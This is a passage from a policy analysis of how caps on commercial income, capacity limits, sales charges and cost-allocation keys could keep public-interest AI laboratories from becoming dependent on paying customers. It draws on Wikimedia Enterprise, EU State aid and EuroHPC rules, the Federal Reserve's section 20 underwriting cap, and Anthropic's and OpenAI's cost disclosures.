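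Suppose that $5 million of Tern's $7.5 million in grants comes from one billionaire, and that the cap counts only $2 million from any single donor. Tern's countable other income falls to $4.5 million and its ceiling to $1.93 million, below its current sales. The rule would stop one donor from enlarging the commercial side, but it would disadvantage a young laboratory with only one large donor. Excluding one-off gifts is easier to defend. A $35 million bequest would raise Tern's ceiling to $18.2 million for a single year, and Tern would still have the customers who signed up that year after the ceiling fell.

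### Over how many years

Wikimedia measures its cap each fiscal year, which suits an organisation with steady donations, but research grants often arrive unevenly. US accounting rules can make recorded income more uneven, because a nonprofit generally records an unconditional grant covering several years as income when the funder commits to it. In the example below, Tern's sales stay at $3 million a year while a $3 million grant is delayed from one year to the next.

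| Year | Grants | Sales | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.5 million | $3 million | 28.6% |
| 2 | $4.5 million | $3 million | 40.0% |
| 3 | $10.5 million | $3 million | 22.2% |
| All three | $22.5 million | $9 million | 28.6% |

A yearly cap of 30% would put Tern in breach in year 2 because of a delay that had nothing to do with its customers. If the cap applied to three years combined, the delay would not cause a breach. The US public support test adds up five years of income.

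Averaging also lets an organisation carry unused allowance into later years. If Tern received $7.5 million in grants every year and sold nothing for two years, a cap averaged over three years would let it sell $9.6 million in the third. Customers would supply 56% of its income that year. Tern would have hired staff and signed contracts to serve them, so it would find it hard to reduce its sales afterwards.

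US limits on lobbying by charities combine a yearly limit with a four-year limit. The Wikimedia Foundation could spend up to $1 million on lobbying in 2024–25 before owing tax on the excess, and its ceiling over four years was $6 million, or 150% of the four yearly allowances. A charity that normally exceeds the higher ceiling can lose its exemption. The Foundation spent $343,209 over the four years, well below either limit.

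A charter could adapt this structure to commercial income by setting a limit of 30% over three years and 45% in any single year. Tern's delayed grant would not cause a breach, because the commercial share reached only 40% in the worst year, but the sudden jump to 56% would. The two limits are illustrative, and an organisation with steadier income could set them closer together.

### The EU's 20% limit on capacity

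EU law on research aid measures machines, staff and other resources instead of money. A publicly funded research organisation can do some commercial work without bringing its public funding under State aid rules if that work is "ancillary", meaning a sideline. The EU's 2022 framework for research aid sets these conditions:

- The commercial work must be necessary for running the facility or closely tied to its main non-economic work.
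- It must use the same inputs as the non-economic work, such as equipment, materials, staff and fixed capital.
- It may take up no more than 20% of the organisation's overall capacity each year.

If a public computing cluster can supply 10 million GPU-hours a year, a 20% cap lets it sell up to 2 million of them to companies. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing, so 10 million a year is equivalent to about 1,140 chips running without a break. The formula for income does not apply here, because selling GPU-hours doesn't increase the total.

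The cluster has to grow to sell more commercial hours. Each additional commercial hour requires five more hours of capacity, four of which must go to non-economic work. If a customer wanted another 1 million hours, paying for the machines to supply them would not be enough, because the cluster would need another 5 million hours in all.

The limit applies to the cluster's capacity, not its actual use. If researchers used only 4 million hours and companies bought 2 million, companies would have 20% of the capacity but account for a third of the actual use. If maintenance reduced the available hours from 10 million to 9 million, a strict reading would lower the limit from 2 million to 1.8 million. An operator that chose the higher figure could sell 200,000 more hours, so a funder should define capacity in the grant agreement.

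The requirement that commercial work use the same inputs as research prevents a different kind of growth, in which a sideline becomes a second business. Selling spare hours on the researchers' own machines easily meets the requirement. Buying a separate set of machines for banks, with its own sales and support staff, would probably fail it even if those machines made up only 10% of total capacity.

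Above 20%, public money for the commercial part may count as State aid and must meet the conditions for such aid, but the sales do not become illegal. The limit is a threshold for closer supervision, whereas Wikimedia's policy is a promise not to seek sales beyond 30%.

The same 20% figure appears in the recitals of Regulation (EU) No 651/2014, the block exemption regulation, which lets governments grant many kinds of routine aid without prior approval from the European Commission. That regulation was due to expire at the end of 2026, and the Commission has drafted a successor. A charter or grant agreement that borrows the EU limit should state the conditions in full, so that a change in State aid law doesn't unintentionally change the cap.

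### Commercial time on EuroHPC machines

The EU also limits commercial use of the supercomputers it helps to buy through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership between the EU, participating countries and private members. These include the computers at the centre of EuroHPC's AI Factories, which give researchers and companies computing time and technical help for AI projects. Under Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, as originally adopted, paid commercial services could take up no more than 20% of the EU's share of access time on each machine. That share reflects how much of the machine's cost the EU paid.

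The EuroHPC limit on commercial services is 20% of the EU's share of computing time, which is much tighter than 20% of the whole machine. If the EU had paid half the cost of the 10 million GPU-hour cluster, it would control 5 million hours and could allow commercial services up to 1 million of them, or 10% of the total. The other 5 million hours would belong to the countries and partners that paid for them. The EuroHPC limit would not cover those hours, although State aid law still could.

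Regulation (EU) 2026/150 extended EuroHPC's role to AI gigafactories, which are far larger sites that rely heavily on private investment. Investors who pay for most of a site will expect to sell most of its time, so a cap that applies only to the EU's share would do little to limit commercial use. If the EU held 15% of the hours, for example, the other 85% could still be sold freely. A guaranteed minimum for public use would be more useful. Reserving 15% of all hours for public research is arithmetically the same as capping commercial use at 85%, but with a reserved share researchers would know how much time they can count on.

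### Income, cost or capacity

An income cap and a capacity cap can allow different amounts of commercial use because prices vary. Suppose the 10 million GPU-hour cluster receives $16 million a year in public funding, and its operator must choose between a 30% cap on income and a 20% cap on capacity. At any price, the income cap permits $6.86 million of sales and the capacity cap permits 2 million hours.

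| Price per GPU-hour | Capacity it may sell under the 30% income cap | Commercial share of income under the 20% capacity cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 69% | 11% |
| $2 | 34% | 20% |
| $4 | 17% | 33% |

At $1 an hour, the income cap would let companies take more than two-thirds of the machine, crowding out researchers even though most of the organisation's income would still be public money. At $4 an hour, the capacity cap would protect the researchers' time but let companies supply a third of the income. An organisation that fears dependence on customers should cap income, and one that fears losing staff and machines to paying work should cap capacity. The cluster could also adopt both caps and apply whichever was stricter at the current price.

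Cost is a less useful measure for most AI developers because the result depends heavily on how they allocate joint costs. If Tern accepts the $2 million contract, the commercial side accounts for 38% of its $6.5 million training and serving costs when Tern treats all the training as research, and 85% when it splits the training costs in proportion to computing time. Tern would be well under a 50% cap on the commercial share of these costs with the first method and far over it with the second.

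Cost works better as a measure where the commercial side has few shared expenses. Enterprise's expenses were $5.7 million in 2025–26, about 2.6% of the Foundation's $216.6 million, although it supplied 5.3% of revenue. Its 21 permanent staff were about 5% of the workforce, based on the 394 employees the Foundation reported for 2024. All three shares are low, so the choice of measure makes no practical difference at Wikimedia yet. The cost share is lower than the revenue share mostly because Enterprise has a high profit margin, and a cap on costs would let a very profitable service grow much further than a cap on revenue would.

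Measuring the commercial share by capacity avoids only some of the problems with joint costs. Suppose that the cluster uses 4 million GPU-hours to train a model, 2 million to run it for customers, 1 million to run it for the public free of charge, and 3 million for unrelated open research. If only the customers' hours count as commercial, the share is 20%. If the operator divides the training hours between customers and the public in proportion to their use of the model, two-thirds of those hours also count as commercial, and the share rises to 47%. The operator could therefore meet the limit or far exceed it depending on how it allocates training, so a capacity cap for AI needs an allocation key for training as much as a cost cap does.

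## What happens when a cap starts to bind

Wikimedia's cap is still far from binding, but some American banks reached a similar limit in the 1990s. From 1987, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the share of a bank affiliate's revenue that could come from underwriting, which means buying newly issued securities and reselling them to investors. The cap had nothing to do with public-interest work.

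### The Fed's limit on underwriting

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing in securities. Congress didn't define the phrase, so the Fed had to set a numerical limit, as the Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) describes. Reading "principally" as "mainly" would have let a company earn almost half its revenue from these activities. The Fed chose a stricter reading, under which they could not be a substantial part of the business, and set the limit somewhere between 5% and 10% of gross revenue.

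The cap applied to a "section 20 subsidiary", a securities firm in the same corporate group as the bank. It limited the share of the subsidiary's revenue that could come from "ineligible" securities, those the bank could not underwrite itself, such as company shares and most corporate bonds. Revenue from "eligible" securities, above all US government bonds, counted only towards total revenue. The Fed measured the share as a moving average over eight quarters, according to *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan, 1997).

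| Fed decision | Cap | Eligible revenue needed per $1 of ineligible revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $19 |
| 1989 | 10% | $9 |
| December 1996, effective March 1997 | 25% | $3 |

A subsidiary whose eligible revenue never changed could therefore earn more than six times as much from underwriting in 1997 as in 1987.

The cap did not bind at first. *Bank Powers* (1990), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put ineligible revenue at about 3% of the subsidiaries' gross revenue in mid-1989. By the mid-1990s the share was close to 10% at the most active subsidiaries. Kwan thought this could have kept them from expanding into underwriting shares, which pays much higher fees than underwriting bonds but needs a large investment in research and sales staff.

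A cap on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one activity does not stop the firm from becoming large in that activity. In the first half of 1996, with the 10% limit in force, two of the ten biggest underwriters of US corporate debt belonged to banking groups. The Fed had also tried to limit size by holding each subsidiary to 5% of the market in each type of security. A federal appeals court struck that rule down because Congress had been worried about the risk to banks, which a limit on market share did nothing to reduce.

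### How the banks made room

A subsidiary near its limit could do more underwriting if it earned more from other business. GAO warned that banking groups might have to deal heavily in government bonds even if this didn't suit their strategy. Regional banks told GAO that they had to combine poorly matched activities in one subsidiary to earn enough eligible revenue. Some of that business would come from the bank, leaving the bank smaller, less diversified and perhaps less profitable. Fed officials conceded that this might be counterproductive, since it could take safer business away from the bank.

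GAO wrote before the cap had started to bind, so much of this was prediction, but later evidence fits it. In 1996 the Fed noted that the largest subsidiaries earned substantial eligible revenue from the government bond market. *Risk and Return of Banks' Section 20 Securities Affiliates* (Kwan 1998) covers 23 banking groups between 1990 and 1997. Subsidiaries that were primary dealers, the firms that trade government bonds directly with the Fed, held trading assets averaging $20 billion, against $428 million at the others. But the primary dealers belonged to bigger banks, which might have traded government bonds on that scale without any cap.

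Buying bonds was a convenient way to make room for more underwriting because the cap measured gross revenue. For example, a subsidiary that borrows $150 million at 5.9% and buys government bonds yielding 6% receives $9 million in interest. Under a 10% cap, that interest allows $1 million of underwriting revenue, even though the subsidiary earns only $150,000 from the bonds after paying for the loan. If the cap had counted income after borrowing costs, the same purchase would have allowed less than $17,000.

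The Fed also changed which revenue counted toward the cap. Until September 1996, it counted interest on corporate bonds that a subsidiary held for resale. It then stopped counting interest on any debt security that a bank could lawfully hold. According to the Fed's notice, this would have cut counted revenue by 19% to 79% at the subsidiaries most affected, which were primary dealers with large stocks of bonds. For a firm at the top of that range, a 10% cap under the new definition was equivalent to a cap of about 48% under the old one. The Fed rejected a suggestion that the change would invite manipulation, because subsidiaries already reported interest separately from trading profits. Three months later, it also raised the cap.

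Definitions also mattered for enforcement. In March 1996 the Fed fined Swiss Bank Corporation $3.5 million for miscalculating its revenue under the 10% cap, according to American Banker's *Fed's Decision to Fine Swiss Bank*. A spokesman said the bank had simply calculated the figures differently from the Fed.

### Why the limit rose and then disappeared

The Fed's main argument for 25% was that revenue had become a less accurate measure of activity. Corporate bonds and shares brought in higher fees than the securities the Fed had first allowed, so a subsidiary that switched to them would report more ineligible revenue for the same work. Competition had also pushed down brokerage commissions, an important source of eligible revenue. Interest rates had distorted the measure too, and in 1993 the Fed had offered an alternative test that adjusted for them. Only five of the 41 authorised subsidiaries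 were using that test by 1996, because the systems it required were expensive and complicated.

The firms under the cap also wanted it raised. The Federal Reserve received 42 public comments, of which 34 supported the increase. Banks generally backed it, and several asked for a higher cap, usually 49%. Securities firms, which competed with the banks, generally opposed it. Their trade association argued that the increase would remove banks' reason to support wider reform in Congress. Some opponents pointed out that the Fed had ruled in 1987 that anything above 10% was substantial.

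The higher limit made it practical for banks to buy established securities firms instead of building their own. By March 2000 banking groups ran 51 securities subsidiaries, including some well-known firms they had acquired (Furlong 2000, *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and Financial Integration*). The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, signed in November 1999, ended the section 20 limit by allowing banks to affiliate fully with securities firms and insurers. Barth, Brumbaugh and Wilcox (2000), in *The Repeal of Glass-Steagall and the Advent of Broad Banking*, saw the law as ratifying what banks were already doing.

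The Fed had better reasons than industry pressure for raising the percentage, although every change was an increase, which could be read as the industry wearing down the rule. In nine years of supervision, it had found only isolated problems, and newer research cast doubt on the belief that banks' underwriting had caused harm before 1933. GAO had recommended letting banks into the business in phases and supported the revenue limit as a way to do so. The cap served that purpose reasonably well, but it did not last as a permanent boundary between two kinds of business.

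An AI developer's cap would usually have a weaker enforcer than the Fed, which collected quarterly reports and could impose fines. The Wikimedia Foundation's board, for example, sets its own cap and can vote to change it. Even the Fed's limit rose fivefold in ten years, so a cap that depends on the board of the organisation it restrains is unlikely to last longer under similar pressure.

A nonprofit laboratory, however, would find it harder to increase its total revenue. A bank could buy as many government bonds as it could finance, but a laboratory needs grants from funders who may refuse. The danger the cap guards against is also harder to observe. Underwriting losses would have appeared in banks' accounts, so the Fed could learn from experience that the risk was manageable. Customers' influence over what an AI developer builds or chooses not to publish causes no such loss, so ten years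 without an incident would be weaker evidence that the cap was no longer needed.

### Responses to a binding cap

Suppose an AI developer has $40 million in sales and $60 million in other income when a 30% cap takes effect. Its commercial share is 40%, which is over the cap, so it must act. The table shows its options, with the share it would report under each and the share of its actual income that would still come from customers. For sales that move to a sister company, the last column covers both companies together.

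| Response | AI example | Reported share | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise other income | It wins 34 in new grants for its own research | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Pass grants through its books | It receives 34 from a government and hands it on to university AI laboratories | 29.9% | 40% |
| Reclassify sales | It books 10 of a drug company's model subscription as a research grant | 30% | 40% |
| Move sales outside the entity | A sister company takes over 15 of its chatbot subscriptions | 29.4% | 40% |
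| Take payment in kind | A start-up pays 15 in its own shares, which the developer leaves out of its income | 29.4% | 40% |
| Ask for a higher cap | It persuades its main funder to accept 40% so that it can keep up with rivals' spending on computing | 40% | 40% |
| Stop growing | It closes accounts until sales fall to 25 | 29.4% | 29.4% |

Passing grants through to other organizations is the closest equivalent to the banks' government bonds. An extra 34 in grants raises total income from 100 to 134, which lowers the share from sales from 40% to just under 30% without changing sales or the developer's own research. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally can't record money as income if it relays it to a recipient named by the donor, but it usually can if it chooses the recipients itself. A cap should therefore count other income only if the developer spends it on its own work.

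Payment in computing credits can distort sales' share of income more than payment in equity. If a cloud company gives a developer credits worth 10 in exchange for early access to a model, and the developer records them as a gift, the 10 moves from sales to other income, as in the reclassified subscription. The contract test prevents this if the cap covers payments of every kind at market value.

Moving sales outside the capped entity can be legitimate. The Swiss universities that built Apertus count none of the revenue Phoeniqs earns from hosting the model for business customers, and few people would call that evasion. Moving sales becomes evasion if the developer controls the seller or gets the profits back. The Wikimedia Foundation's policy covers companies it owns or controls, but a long-term agreement with an independent seller could produce much the same result.

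The table omits another way to comply by shrinking. Instead of closing accounts, a developer could cut its prices by 36%, which would bring sales down to the ceiling of 25.7 without losing any customers. It would lose about 14 of income either way, but closing accounts would save the cost of serving them, so a cap gives a struggling laboratory a reason to turn users away rather than cut prices. One section 20 subsidiary told GAO that the 10% limit left it no incentive to win market share by pricing below cost.

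### Frontier scale

If sales are capped at 30% of total income, every dollar of sales requires about $2.33 of other income. OpenAI's customers were paying about $50 billion a year in November 2026, so it would need about $117 billion a year in grants, donations or public funding. Selling the OpenAI Foundation's entire interest in the company at its end-of-2025 value of $167 billion would cover that for about 17 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which would require about $159 billion a year of other income.

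The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $1 billion in grants over a year. If one developer received all of it, a 30% cap would permit about $430 million of sales, roughly three days of OpenAI's revenue.

Setting a higher percentage doesn't solve the problem. A developer with $50 billion of sales and $1 billion of other income gets about 98% of its income from sales. With $1 billion of other income, a 98% cap permits $49 billion of sales and a 99% cap permits $99 billion, so raising the cap by one percentage point roughly doubles the ceiling. Disputes over whether small sums count as other income would then move the limit by billions of dollars.

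Growth makes compliance even harder. If a developer at its cap grew as fast as Anthropic, it would need twelve times as much other income within a year to stay within it.

Caps on the share of income therefore don't suit today's leading commercial developers, but size is only part of the reason. Fraunhofer, Germany's network of applied research institutes, says it has more than 30,000 employees and an annual budget of €3.6 billion. Industry paid for €966 million of Fraunhofer's €3.2 billion of contract research in 2025, or about 30%, according to Envisioning's *The Fraunhofer contract-research model*. A large organisation can get most of its income from outside industry if governments are willing to pay.

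A new laboratory could also adopt a cap before it had any customers. The cap would then largely determine how big the laboratory could become, and its founders would have to accept that it might never train the most expensive models. OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2019 and took investors' money under a profit cap instead.

A rule that no leading developer could meet would be more likely to make developers give up their public duties than to keep them from becoming giant businesses, the outcome some people might want. A PBC that had to choose between $50 billion of sales and a clause in its charter would try to amend the charter. Any customers that a capped nonprofit turned away could go to a company without a cap. A large developer could comply more easily with a capacity rule. Reserving 10% of its computing time for public-interest work would reduce its sales but would not require it to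 find donors.

### A rising charge on sales

A softer design would let a developer sell as much as it liked but require it to give part of its revenue above a threshold to an independent public-interest fund. The rates below are illustrative, and each applies only to the revenue within its band.

| Annual sales | Charge |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 5% |
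| Above $50 billion | 10% |

At $50 billion of sales, OpenAI would pay $2.18 billion a year, more than twice what its Foundation has pledged. At $68 billion, Anthropic would pay $3.98 billion, or 5.9% of its sales.

The charge would weaken the incentive to cheat. Relabelling a $1 million contract can save a developer the whole contract under a cap, but at most $100,000 under this schedule. Passing grants through its accounts would gain a developer nothing, because the charge doesn't depend on total income. A developer could still reduce the charge by moving sales to another company. If Anthropic split its business into two equal companies, their combined charge would be $2.76 billion instead of $3.98 billion. To prevent this, the charge would have to apply to the whole group.

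A charge on sales also falls on developers that make no profit. A quarter of Anthropic's annual charge would have raised its third-quarter operating loss from $567 million to about $1.56 billion, while a charge on profits would have collected nothing. A developer might respond by raising its prices or cutting work that earns no revenue, such as safety research, which the charge was supposed to support. Letting it deduct what it spends on such work would remove the incentive to cut it, but someone would then have to decide which costs qualify.

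The charge would pay for public-interest work, but the developer would depend on its customers as much as before, and the fund would depend on them too. If a developer held back an unsafe product, the fund would lose income, so its trustees would have a financial reason to want the product released. The OpenAI Foundation already has a similar conflict because its wealth is largely OpenAI stock.

### Public funding that follows industry income

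Governments can also vary their own contribution. According to Fraunhofer, at most one third of its budget is base funding from the German federal and state governments, and at least two thirds comes from competitive contracts with companies and public bodies. Envisioning describes each institute's base grant as growing with its income from industry. Unlike a cap, this model encourages institutes to sell more, but a funder could adapt the principle to keep public money in proportion to sales.

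To test this with invented rates, suppose that Tern Lab's public funder adds 50 cents for every extra dollar of sales. If Tern signs the $2 million customer, its sales rise to $4.5 million and its grants to $8.5 million, so its commercial share is 34.6%, compared with 37.5% without the extra funding. Once Tern reached its 30% ceiling, the funder would have to add $2.33 for each further dollar of sales to hold the share there. Few governments would agree to let a laboratory's sales determine how much public money it receives.

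The funder could do the reverse and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar of sales above the 30% ceiling of $3.21 million. With $4.5 million of sales, Tern would lose about $640,000 in grants, and its commercial share would rise to 39.6%. The penalty might discourage Tern from signing the contract, but if Tern signed anyway, it would depend even more on customers.

A better adaptation would turn Fraunhofer's ceiling on base funding into a floor. If a government promised that public money would make up at least two thirds of Tern's income, it would have to provide $9 million alongside $4.5 million of sales, which is $1.5 million more than Tern receives now. To control its spending, the government would need a say over new contracts, because each additional $1 million of sales would commit it to another $2 million.

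## Separate accounts and the problem of shared costs

Tern Lab could stay under its 30% cap every year and still spend part of its grants on serving customers. To detect this, its accountants must divide its costs as well as its income. Costs are harder to divide because an AI developer spends most of its money on models and machines that its commercial and public-interest work both use.

### How accountants build the two accounts

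Accountants begin with direct costs, which arise on one side only. The commercial account bears the salaries of sales staff and the fees a developer pays companies to resell its model. These fees can be large. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because it paid partners $2.7 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Direct costs on the public-interest side might include a grant programme or a team that publishes research on the dangers of AI. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme in the third quarter of 2026, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported. That charge would probably go to the public-interest side,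 though the programme funds charities' work rather than Anthropic's own.

Accountants then trace the shared costs for which there are records of who used what, such as timesheets for engineers and usage logs for computing clusters. They must still make choices, such as how to treat idle time. Suppose a cluster costs $16 million a year and could supply 10 million GPU-hours, of which researchers use 4 million and customers 2 million. If the accountants divide the cost by hours used, customers bear a third of it, or $5.3 million. If they divide it by hours available, customers bear a fifth, or $3.2 million, and the public-interest side bears the cost of the idle machines.

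In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Commissioner* (1984), a US federal appeals court ruled on how to divide the fixed costs of a university fieldhouse used for both student activities and commercial events. The university had divided them according to the hours when the building was in use and deducted the commercial share from its taxable commercial income. The IRS wanted to spread the costs over all the hours when the building was available, which would have shrunk the deduction. The court accepted the university's method as reasonable.

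AI developers also use several kinds of chip, and an hour on one does not provide the same computing power as an hour on another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on theoretical operations per second. A developer could trace its costs in the same unit. But actual speed varies with the task, so a unit that overstates the performance of one type of chip would shift costs onto the side that used more of that type.

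The remaining costs are joint and need an allocation key. The largest is usually the cost of training the model. When a customer uses an hour on a shared cluster, researchers lose that hour, but a trained model doesn't wear out, so use by one side leaves no less for the other. A usage log can record who ran the model, but it can't be used to establish who caused the cost of training it.

### What EU law requires

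EU law makes separate accounts a condition of some public funding. Article 26 of Regulation 651/2014, *Investment aid for research infrastructures*, covers aid for building or upgrading research facilities, which can include computing centres. Its original 2014 wording requires a facility that does both economic and non-economic work to account separately for the financing, costs and revenues of each, using "consistently applied and objectively justifiable cost accounting principles." The facility must also charge market prices.

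The accounts determine how much public money the facility may keep. Aid may cover at most 50% of the investment costs on the economic side, while public money for the non-economic side is not State aid and has no such ceiling. Suppose a computing centre costs €100 million and expects companies to account for 40% of its activity. Governments could pay all of the €60 million research share and half of the €40 million commercial share, or €80 million in total. If companies' share turns out to be 60%, the maximum falls to €40 million plus €30 million, or €70 million. Article 26 requires governments to have a way of recovering the €10 million difference.

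That €10 million may depend on how the facility measures its commercial share. If companies used 40% of the machine's hours but supplied 60% of its income, a facility that measured by hours would owe nothing. Payments can also understate use, because Article 26 lets a company that financed at least 10% of the facility get access on better terms than other customers.

The EU's framework for research aid applies the same principle to research organisations more widely. The law firm CMS's *State aid for research and development and innovation* explains that public funding of their non-economic work falls outside State aid rules if separate accounts prevent cross-subsidy. Organisations that rely on the 20% capacity limit instead still need usage records to prove they meet it. The commercial share of income is not capped, so it cannot serve as an alternative test. According to CMS, the EU's Court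 of Justice has held that a body can earn most of its revenue from economic activities and still be a research organisation, provided that independent research is its primary goal.

The Transparency Directive (2006/111/EC) extends the duty beyond research to companies that either hold special rights from the state or receive compensation for providing a public service, and that also do other business. These companies must keep separate internal accounts, assign or allocate all costs and revenues on consistent and objectively justifiable principles, and establish those principles clearly. The directive generally exempts companies with annual sales below €40 million. It would probably apply to a large AI developer that sold subscriptions and also had a public service mandate from a government to run a free assistant for citizens, unless an open tender had fixed the compensation.

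None of these rules specifies an allocation key. "Consistently applied" stops an organisation from switching keys to suit the year's results, and "objectively justifiable" requires a reason an outsider could accept, but several keys can meet both conditions. Accounting labels can also mislead. EARTO (2018) warns its members that "economic" in State aid law does not mean the same as "lucrative" in national tax law, so a laboratory may have to classify the same costs in two ways. Many institutes also use "contract research" for joint projects that the EU treats as non-economic, so an account with that title may contain both economic and non-economic work.

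### What published cost figures leave undivided

Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed its costs in unusual detail in its October 2026 prospectus. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divided the total as follows, taking the cost of serving customers from the prospectus and estimating the other two figures.

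| Use of computing | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic runs its machines as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The last line of the table therefore combines work that separate accounts would have to divide. It covers the training of models that customers pay for, experiments, the company's own use of Claude and, presumably, safety research, some of which might belong entirely to the public-interest side. If nobody could assign any of it directly, customers' share of the computing bill could range from $2.38 billion (27% of the total) to $8.31 billion (93%).

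The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's apparent profitability. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. Like most software companies, it counts product development as research, not as a cost of sales. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, calculated that counting half of research and development spending as a cost of sales, a share it called arbitrary, would reduce this margin to about 55.5%. On the same figures, counting all of it would reduce the margin to about 26%.

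There is a good reason to move at least some of the training cost to the commercial account. Models released in the previous six months earned over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A software company can sell a finished product for years, but Anthropic has to keep training new models to maintain its sales, so serving customers is a large part of why it trains them.

Outside estimates of OpenAI's spending also do not separate paying customers from everyone else, because they divide costs by stage of work. Epoch AI put the company's computing costs in 2024 at about $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for inference (running finished models for users). It projected that the research and training figure would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has offered estimates for five leading developers,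 again split into research, training and inference.

A developer's research spending covers more than the cost of any one model. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to work such as experiments, and one experiment may help several later models or none. Spending can also come before a model's release, so Epoch AI matched the two Chinese companies' costs in each period to models released one quarter later. A developer that trains a model in December and starts selling it in January must decide whether to count the training cost in the year it paid for the machines or the year customers used the model.

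Analysts sometimes allocate costs in proportion to revenue because they have no better data. Epoch AI (2026) estimated how much OpenAI spent on inference in the months after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 by taking an estimate for the whole year and assuming that the period's share of computing matched its share of revenue. This gave about $4 billion of costs against $6 billion of revenue. The method is reasonable for an outsider, but it would be wrong if OpenAI's free users had grown faster than its sales. A developer can measure its computing from its own logs, so it doesn't need this assumption.

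Computing costs also vary with the contract. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. About $5 billion of that paid for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Suppose short-term capacity costs twice as much per hour and a public-interest project uses 10% of all the hours. The project costs $990 million at the average price, about $740 million if Anthropic treats it as running on the long-term contracts, and about $1.48 billion if Anthropic treats it as the reason for renting extra machines. The lowest figure is the fairest if sales growth caused the shortage, as Anthropic's account suggests. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that customer demand exceeds its available computing.

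Because computing is in short supply, no set of accounts would record the full cost of public-interest work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If it could have sold more at that rate, using $100 million of computing for open research would have cost it up to $680 million in lost sales, before deducting partners' fees. Accountants would record only the $100 million, though the managers who allocate the machines would be thinking of the larger figure.

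### One model, four results

A simple example shows how much depends on the allocation key. A developer spends $100 million on training a model, $10 million on running it free for the public and $30 million on running it for customers. Customers pay $120 million and grants bring in $6.3 million, so the developer loses $13.7 million on total spending of $140 million. Customers account for 80% of the text that the model processes.

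Four methods of charging the training to the commercial side give four different answers, all in millions of dollars:

- **Incremental cost.** Without customers, the developer would still spend 100 + 10 = 110. Customers therefore add 140 − 110 = 30, and the commercial surplus is 120 − 30 = 90.
- **Shapley value.** This method, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages what each side adds over every order in which the sides could join. If the public side comes first, customers add 30. If customers come first, they add 100 + 30 = 130. The average is 80, so the surplus is 120 − 80 = 40.
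- **Usage key.** Customers bear 80% of the training, or 80, plus their own 30. Their cost is 110 and the surplus is 120 − 110 = 10.
- **Income key.** Customers supply 120 of the 126.3 in income, or 95%. They bear 95 of the training plus their own 30, which makes 125. The result is 120 − 125 = −5, a deficit.

| Method | Commercial cost | Commercial result | Public-interest result | Share of spending on the public interest |
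|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 30 | +90 | −103.7 | 79% |
| Shapley value | 80 | +40 | −53.7 | 43% |
| Usage key | 110 | +10 | −23.7 | 21% |
| Income key | 125 | −5 | −8.7 | 11% |

The two results add up to −13.7 in every row because the key doesn't change how much the developer receives or spends. But depending on the key, the developer could truthfully tell the public that 79% of its spending serves the public interest, or that 11% does. Which key it prefers may depend on the audience. Assigning few costs to the commercial side makes the public side look generous and the customers look profitable, while assigning more would reduce any tax on commercial profits.

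The incremental method assigns to customers only the costs they add. This suits a laboratory that would have trained the same model anyway and sells access to it on the side, but it is hard to justify for a company that trains a new model every few months to keep its customers.

The Shapley value avoids the question of which activity came first, but it depends on how many activities the accounts list. If the accounts list one commercial activity and one public-interest activity, and both need the model, each pays half of the training cost. If the developer lists its free chatbot and its open research separately, the commercial side pays only a third. Its total cost falls from 80 to 63.3, and its surplus rises from 40 to 56.7. If the developer instead lists subscriptions and business sales separately, the commercial side pays two-thirds, and its surplus falls from 40 to 23.3.

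A usage key splits shared costs in proportion to something the developer can count, so the result depends on the unit. In this example, customers account for 80% of the text but 75% of the running costs, since 30 of the 40 spent on running the model goes on them. Using running costs as the key would lower the commercial cost to 105 and raise the surplus to 15. A usage key can also miss use that never passes through the developer's own machines. Epoch AI does not count the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as a separate category, and a developer's logs might omit a partner's customers in the same way. If a partner served as many customers as this developer does, customers' true share of the text would be 89% instead of 80%.

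The income key is the weakest of the four for spotting cross-subsidy. Suppose the developer's grants rise from $6.3 million to $120 million while its customers, prices and machines stay the same. Customers now supply half of the income, so they bear half of the training cost. The cost assigned to them falls from $125 million to $80 million, and a deficit of $5 million becomes a surplus of $40 million. The commercial side looks healthier because the new grants pay for training that customers previously covered.

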